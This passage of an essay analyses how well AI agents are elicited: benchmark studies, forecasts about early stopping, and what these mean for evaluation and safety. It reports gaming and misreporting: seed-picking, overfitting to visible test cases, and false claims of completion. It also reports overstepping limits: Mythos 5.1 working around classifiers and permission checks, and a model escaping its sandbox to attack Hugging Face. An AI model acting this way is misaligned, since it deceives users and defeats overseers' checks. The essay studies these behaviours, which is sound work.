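Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit answers to a scoring service without limit, and some tried to raise their scores by picking lucky random seeds. Wen's team later tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

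*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods, tried them and read one another's results for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models. It calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, and combined these fractions so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

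The agents never saw the held-out benchmarks, yet their top methods beat the untrained model on all ten. The monitor stopped them from copying a stronger model's answers. About three quarters of their methods used text the target model had written, which makes much of this work elicitation in the ordinary sense.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

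These figures don't show that the agents are better researchers, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore decline to treat the figures as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. A fairer test would let both humans and agents run experiments and see their scores, with the same number of attempts each.

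The two studies differ on how much a human starting point helps. Wen's agents progressed faster when each began with a different research direction. In the August study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. The August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them the variety that Wen's agents lacked.

Chen's team also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution reached 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this same audit score, so part of the result may not carry over to other tests.

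### When the score covers only part of the job

*AgentSWE*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary commissioned work. In its 25 tasks, a coding agent builds another agent from a written requirement (ten tasks), adds features to an existing one (ten) or tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score (five). For the building and editing tasks, the coding agent gets two example cases. Wang's team then runs the finished agent on six new cases that test the rest of the written requirement. There is no human baseline.

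Even the best coding agents did poorly, averaging 19.1 out of 100 for building and 31.6 for editing. For the score-raising tasks, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the starting score and 100 that each agent closed. Raising a score from 60 to 62, for example, closes 5% of the gap. None of the five coding agents averaged more than 5%, and nine of the 25 runs made the product worse.

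High scores on the example cases did not predict high scores on new cases. Eleven building runs ended with at least 90 points on the examples, but their products averaged 9.9 on the new cases. In one score-raising task, DeepSeek V4 Pro sorted requests by keyword and sent each to instructions written for a type of task it had seen. Its score rose by 59 points on the visible cases and fell by 15 on the others.

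Coding agents also sometimes ignored explicit feedback. In eight of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten editing runs, the finished product still violated a requirement that the feedback had flagged as violated. The record contradicted only 9 of 61 final reports on building and score-raising tasks, and all nine claimed full completion.

Lin's loop had a much easier problem than the coding agents in *AgentSWE*. Its score covered every task used to judge the result, a program undid harmful changes, and the tasks stayed the same. The coding agents had to infer from the requirement what the examples left out. Their results also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33, 33 and 91 on the same editing task. Wang's main results rest on one attempt per task, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the low averages are not in much doubt.

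### Improving a score and noticing a shortfall

Improving a scaffold against a score that someone else provides is different from deciding, during an unscored task, that one's own effort falls short. The main experiments provide the following:

| Experiment | Who set the goal | Where the score came from | Held-out tasks | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Researchers | Benchmark tests | Only in a later transfer test | Scaffolds designed by people |
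| Lee and colleagues | Researchers | Labelled examples | Yes | Earlier scaffolds |
| Rank and colleagues | Researchers | Benchmark that the agent could run | Test questions barred from training | Developers' own trained versions |
| Wen and colleagues | Researchers | Scoring service | Answers hidden; two ideas tried on new datasets | Two people, seven days |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Researchers | Separate evaluator | Yes | 30 ideas, without revision |
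| Wang and colleagues | Researchers | A few example cases | Yes | None |

In all six cases, people set the goal and provided a score. In several, they also decided when the model would stop. Lin's loop ran for ten rounds and Lee's for a fixed number, regardless of how the model judged its progress. Fulcrum Research's agents could decide when to submit, and they left most of a large budget unused. The strong results from Lin's and Lee's loops are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would have started the loop, or kept it going, by itself.

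*AgentSWE* comes closest to testing whether a model notices a shortfall, because a coding agent that reread the requirement could see that its examples didn't cover everything. Wang's team also ran two of the building tasks with no example cases. The average fell from 34 with two examples to zero with none on a task to build a PDF translator, and from 34 to 4 on a task to build a slide maker. However, the examples also show how to start the product and what it must deliver, so the coding agents may have failed because they lacked that information. The team made only three attempts per condition, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

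A model without a score could try to make one. In Automated Capability Discovery (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model invents tasks to test what another model, or a copy of itself, can and can't do, and the system grades the answers automatically. This produced thousands of tasks, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the grades. The method can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. But it tests a model's abilities in general, whereas an agent in the middle of a migration has to check whether that migration is finished. The method can also miss weaknesses that both models share, because the first model can't write tests for problems it doesn't identify.

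In a small trial in *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues told the coding agent to write extra test cases and run its product from start to finish. Its average score rose from 39 to 49 on the PDF translator, which is within the normal variation between attempts, and from 30 to 31 on the slide maker. The instruction did not clearly help, and it still came from a person.

A proper test of noticing would give an agent a large task, a generous budget and permission to change its scaffold or start fresh instances, but no score and no reminder. The researchers would grade the result with tests that the agent never sees. They would run the same model in its default setup, with access to the score, and with a skilled human elicitor, all at the same budget. The share of the elicitation gap that the agent closes alone is then

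(S_alone − S_default) / (S_best − S_default)

The invented team with 50 migration tasks had a default pass rate of 36% and a best rate of 62% at $20 per task. If an agent reached 49% alone, it would have closed half the gap. If the same agent reached 60% with access to the score, most of the shortfall at 49% would come from not knowing how well it was doing.

The test also needs tasks that are already finished. Suppose an agent receives 50 complete migrations and 50 incomplete ones, each with a report claiming success. If it resumes work on 45 of the incomplete ones and 5 of the complete ones, it can tell them apart. If it resumes work on 45 of each, it is continuing whether or not the work is finished. In a separate group of runs, researchers could ask the agent "did you finish?" at the end. If it answered correctly but had not resumed work unprompted, it would be able to recognize incomplete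 work but not be checking for it on its own.

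## Can models be expected to reach their own ceiling unaided?

Models will probably come close to their ceiling without help on tasks like those they trained on, at similar budgets. They are much less likely to do so on very large projects or on work that is hard to check. The argument that they will eventually get there on everything has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Elicitation consists largely of writing software and instructions.
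2. Models are getting better at this kind of elicitation.
3. A model can elicit itself in this way while it works.
4. Training rewards it for doing so, because a model that gets more out of itself earns higher scores.
5. The elicitation gap will therefore close as models improve.

In the library migration, the agent would write a script that lists every file still importing the old library, keep working until the list was empty, and hand over to a fresh instance when its context window filled up. Current models can easily write all of this.

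### The part of elicitation that isn't software

The first premise fits much of what Greenblatt and Carlini did, which was to write tests, stop hooks and checklists. In its essay on massive software tasks, Redwood Research counts some prompting and scaffolding experiments as easy to verify, provided there is a good, cheap benchmark. Models should therefore be good at this part of elicitation.

But an elicitor also has to know what the user wants, and models are worse at finding that out. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents for a simulated business user and have to ask for the requirements. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of the relevant points, the most of any model, while people drew out 83%. Builds scored higher when the model had drawn out more requirements, but mainly because stronger models were better at both asking and building. Among the weak and medium models, the correlation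 was slightly negative.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) shows a larger shortfall. With full information, models solved 64–88% of its software tasks in at least one of three attempts. If they had to decide for themselves when to ask a human for missing details, the best model solved 12%. Agents tended to fill the gaps with confident guesses based on common engineering practice. They couldn't have discovered facts that only the user knew by working harder, but they could have asked for them.

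The reply is that asking questions is a habit that training can change. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a study of ordinary conversation, seven models asked for clarification on only 0.8% to 8.8% of vague requests, and larger models were not consistently better. Prompting raised the rate, but the benefit soon levelled off, because a prompt can make a model ask more often without teaching it what to ask. Reinforcement learning also improved the questions, without harming the model's general abilities. Asking helps only when someone is there to answer, so an agent that runs overnight still has to guess or wait.

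### Whether a model knows what it can do

There is good evidence for the second premise. Models have improved other models' scaffolds when given a score, and developers report progress in everyday use. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes the model, released in June 2026, as significantly more dependable than Opus 4.8 at running several subagents (instances it launches to do part of the work). The model is also good at updating its own instruction files as it learns from a task. Instructions people wrote for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse.

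However, a model learns about prompting mostly from text about older models, so it may lack information about its own newest abilities. Willison quotes instructions in which Anthropic tells Claude when Fable 5 came out, because the release happened after Claude's training data ends. Accounts of what users got the model to do after its release can't be in that data either.

Practice can partly make up for this. Reinforcement learning happens after the model has been trained on most of its text, and it rewards what the model can do now. An agent can also try a method and record whether it worked. But it first has to judge the attempt worthwhile, and Claude Mythos Preview at first refused even to look for a better attack on AES.

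The main objection to the third premise is that a model often can't tell when it needs help. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they can't answer.

Models can partly recognize their limits, though. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could answer science questions directly or first search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they later got wrong than on those they got right. Yang's team found that reinforcement learning can improve this self-assessment while largely preserving problem-solving ability, and that the improvement carries over to the unfamiliar settings they tested.

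These experiments test whether a model expects to fail on a question. An agent halfway through a project also has to judge whether another round of work would help. Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5 to compare every progress claim with a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This is evidence that the model can check such claims when a person tells it to, but not that it will do so unprompted.

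### Reinforcement learning as elicitation

Reinforcement learning can train a model to do unprompted what an elicitor would otherwise have to ask for. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts at a migration, an agent searches for leftover files before stopping, and that those attempts usually score highest. Training makes the search more common until the agent does it nearly every time. The agent could already run the search before training, but now the user no longer needs to ask "did you finish?"

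In 2025, Greenblatt argued on these grounds that the elicitation overhang, the abilities in current models that nobody has yet brought out, had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. He expected large-scale reinforcement learning to elicit a model reasonably well on the types of task and at the budgets used in training.

Greenblatt also proposed a rough limit on the gap for messier work, assuming that better elicitation could at most make a model as good at messy tasks as it is at the tasks it trained on. If a model had a time horizon of eight hours on the types of task it trained on and two hours on messy ones, better elicitation could at most quadruple the second. He acknowledged that working out how far performance transfers isn't simple. He thought that spending vastly more on inference might bring forward six to twelve months of progress.

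Critics answered that people keep finding new ways to use old models and will know more in three years. Hofstätter and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes brought out a model's latent capabilities long after its release. A limit based on familiar tasks is also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has thought to train or test.

By 2026, Greenblatt had found more underelicitation on very large software tasks than he expected. In the Redwood Research essay, he extends this to other large tasks at the limit of what models can do.

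This is compatible with his earlier view, because the gap can shrink on small tasks while a new one opens on large tasks. These invented success rates show how:

| Task and model | Default | Best known method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour tasks, older model | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Two-hour tasks, newer model | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| Three-month projects, older model | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
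| Three-month projects, newer model | 15% | 50% | 35 points |

The older model fails the three-month projects in any scaffold, so it has almost no elicitation gap there. The newer model is good enough for the scaffold to affect its results on those projects. Training has already elicited it on two-hour tasks, but few task attempts in training last for weeks. Greenblatt's 2025 claim was about budgets like those in training, and even then he thought that messy, hard-to-check work might be underelicited.

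Much of the gap on large projects may come from how the work is divided. In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, a reader proposed measuring time horizon by how long each person would need if a large team did the project in short shifts and each person worked only one. Greenblatt agreed that the models' horizon on his tasks might be only a few days by this measure, and said his scaffold mostly divides up tasks. He added that models are already extremely good, compared with people, at picking up the state of a complex project from clear notes. If the scaffold mostly contributes dividing work and leaving notes, models could plausibly learn to do both themselves.

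### What training does not reward

The fourth premise is the weakest. Developers can't train on projects as expensive as the largest ones users run. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000, so eight attempts at each of 1,000 such projects would cost about $160 million. Greenblatt thinks training at the scale of real use generally won't be practical, but that good habits may transfer from smaller tasks without much difficulty. Correcting a habit can also go too far. He found Opus 4.5 a bit too sparing with resources and Opus 4.6 a bit too wasteful.

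Training may also penalise length more heavily than the user would. In the earlier length-penalty model, this led to early stopping on large tasks. Developers could reduce the mismatch by training on real customers' work. Redwood Research, in its essay on misalignment, expects them to have an incentive to do so, since it could address both low effort and work that only looks good. But a customer's approval is an imperfect measure of quality.

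When work is very hard to check, there may be no good score to train on. Redwood Research warns in its essay on capability elicitation and risk that if graders can't recognise competent work, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to steer models on tasks that people can't supervise, including methods that rely on easier tasks that people can supervise. No technique performed reliably well on the three realistic difficulties they studied.

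In Greenblatt's experience, models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks of this kind. Some of these tasks may become easier to grade as models improve. A grader can't usefully rank attempts at an experiment if they are all hopeless, but once some are partly right, the grader can use a list of requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. Such a list helps less with choosing a research question, where experts may disagree about the requirements.

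### A ceiling that keeps rising

Even if all four premises hold, the gap may not close. Training the next model might remove a share k of the current gap G, while new methods and newly feasible tasks add g points. The next gap is then

(1 − k) × G + g

The invented migration team had a gap of 26 points. If each new model removes 60% of the gap (k = 0.6) and new methods add 9 points each time (g = 9), the gap falls to 19.4, then 16.8, then 15.7, and settles at g/k, or 15 points. Each new model would fix most of its predecessor's faults, but people would still find it underelicited by about the same amount.

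A defender of the argument can reply that models will increasingly invent the new methods themselves. This would help, but searching for a method uses up the budget. The Opus 4.6 agents that developed better training methods in Anthropic's April 2026 study spent about $18,000, while an agent with $20 for a migration has to spend most of it on the migration. Someone with more money will often have found a method that the working agent hasn't. The agent could read about published methods, but it would then depend on other people's elicitation.

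A model that deliberately underperformed would also stay below its ceiling, however good it was at elicitation.

### Forecasts and newer models

In the Redwood Research essay on misalignment, Greenblatt forecast in April 2026 that early stopping, along with overselling and hidden problems, had about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance of being virtually eliminated. The 70% also includes the case where the behaviour is no longer one of the main obstacles to using models.

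These forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, similarly hard to check, and done with similar autonomy. A new model that finishes all his old projects would therefore not settle the question. He thinks the problems will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check. With less confidence, he expects similar problems on work that is only quite hard to check and subtler ones on easier work.

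Anthropic's guides suggest that early stopping has become less common but still happens. In October 2025, *Claude 4 best practices* recommended telling the model: "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining." The June 2026 guide to Fable 5 describes early stopping as rare. Late in a long session, the model may state its next step without taking it, and a reply of "continue" is enough to restart it. It may occasionally cut its work short over concern about its remaining context, most often when the scaffold shows it a token countdown.

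Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the guide to the next version, released in September, still recommends extra prompting for long unsupervised tasks. According to the guide, the model otherwise sometimes describes its next step instead of doing it, or asks permission for something the user already requested, and so doesn't use its full capability. Anthropic supplies two passages for the system prompt. The first produces most of the effect, and much of that comes from its opening sentence, which tells the model it is working autonomously. This passage can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, the weakness that *HiL-Bench* measures.

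Fable 5.1 also sometimes does too much, such as fixing nearby code or adding more tests than a change needs. Telling it to leave out such extras reduces them substantially, with no measurable change in task success.

Other models show the same mixture. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers early stopping in long agent prompts for Claude Haiku 5.5 and excessive checking for another model. The blogger 0x4d44 reported in the summer of 2026 that Opus 5 would stop after perhaps 30 minutes on a goal that GPT-5.6 Sol would work on all night. Sol spent more than 15 hours fixing a performance problem, while Opus 5 spent three days on a different one without making progress. This is one person's experience over a few days, and the lack of progress suggests that early stopping wasn't Opus 5's only weakness.

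None of these sources gives a rate, and none describes tasks like Greenblatt's. They fit his forecast of a large reduction, but the behaviour had not been virtually eliminated by September 2026. Its form may also have changed. Opus 4.5 claimed to have finished work it had skipped, whereas the Fable guides mostly describe a model that announces the next step without taking it, or asks whether to take it. A scaffold can detect either of these much more easily than a false claim of completion.

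### What evaluators should infer

A model's score without help is a lower bound on its ability. If the prompt doesn't tell Fable 5.1 that it is working alone, it may stop to ask for permission and be marked as failing, when one more sentence in the prompt might have kept it going. Anthropic also warns that testing Fable 5 only on simple work tends to understate what it can do.

A skilled person's best attempt at elicitation, like the model's own, can fall short of the model's ceiling. People can try only a few methods, and instructions written for older models can make a new one perform worse. Suppose a model scores 49% alone, 62% in a scaffold that a person designed, and 66% after it revises that scaffold. Its ceiling is at least 66%, and a later method could raise its score further. An upper bound on risk still needs separate assumptions about deployment.

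Benchmark scores can also overstate how well models work unaided. The models in *HiL-Bench* did well when they had all the information, so a test that supplies everything would greatly overstate their performance when they have to find out what is missing. Evaluators should therefore report what information the agent had and whether it could ask for more. METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests is a similar warning, but METR doesn't treat it as proof of a fundamental capability limit.

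A report should also state the budget, the scaffold with its prompts, and how the runs ended. Two agents could each solve 40 of 100 tasks but fail in different ways. One might end 45 of its 60 failed runs with instructed work undone and most of its budget left, while the other tries the hard part in 45 of its failed runs and gets it wrong. A stop hook would probably help the first agent much more. Their scores wouldn't reveal this difference, but counting how many failures ended in a claim of completion, a question, a time limit or a budget limit would. The report should also give the date, because the best available method may be different six months later.

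### Does underelicitation make models safer?

Some people see early stopping as a safety benefit because, all else equal, an agent that gives up is less dangerous than one that never does. The blogger 0x4d44 makes this argument after an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 0x4d44 writes that stopping periodically is one way to keep a model from doing anything too bad, although users also want their work done without constant interruptions.

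Evidence from newer models gives this concern some support. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a task. It also sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started subagents with permission checks disabled. A model less driven to finish tasks would have less reason to do these things.

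Underelicitation may also slow AI development. Greenblatt thinks faster progress in capabilities is bad, so he regards the commercial benefit of fixing these problems as a downside of working on them.

Even so, he tentatively considers underelicitation slightly bad for safety overall. One reason is that people need a more capable model to get the same useful work, and he expects the danger from a scheming model to depend mostly on its underlying capability. Suppose a safety team needs 60 units of work. If models deliver 80% of their capability, a model with a capability of 75 is enough. If they deliver only half, the team needs a model with a capability of 120 and takes on more risk.

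The other reason is that the loss may fall more heavily on safety research, much of which is hard to check. Companies have a strong incentive to fix early stopping in ordinary software work, but a weaker one to make models try hard at confusing conceptual questions. In the Redwood Research essay on misalignment, Greenblatt expects people to hand much of safety research over to AI systems, perhaps in a hurry. If those systems produce poor work that looks good, people may not notice until they depend on it.

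Early stopping is also a poor safeguard against misuse. A malicious user can restart the agent in a loop or add Anthropic's published sentence to the prompt, and an agent can do serious damage in its first 30 minutes. Permission checks and spending limits would restrain a persistent agent more reliably, if the agent can't get around them. Early stopping mainly protects against accidents in ordinary use, but it also leaves users with unfinished work.

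The effect on safety also depends on how developers fix the problem. Better graders for routine coding would do little for safety work that is hard to check. Training on real customers' projects could improve more kinds of work, but Greenblatt warns that it might also teach models to pursue success over longer periods and in the real world, for example by making sure nobody discovers a shortcut. He recommends that safety researchers focus on getting models to do good work on the tasks that are hardest to check, because companies have the least incentive to solve that problem themselves.
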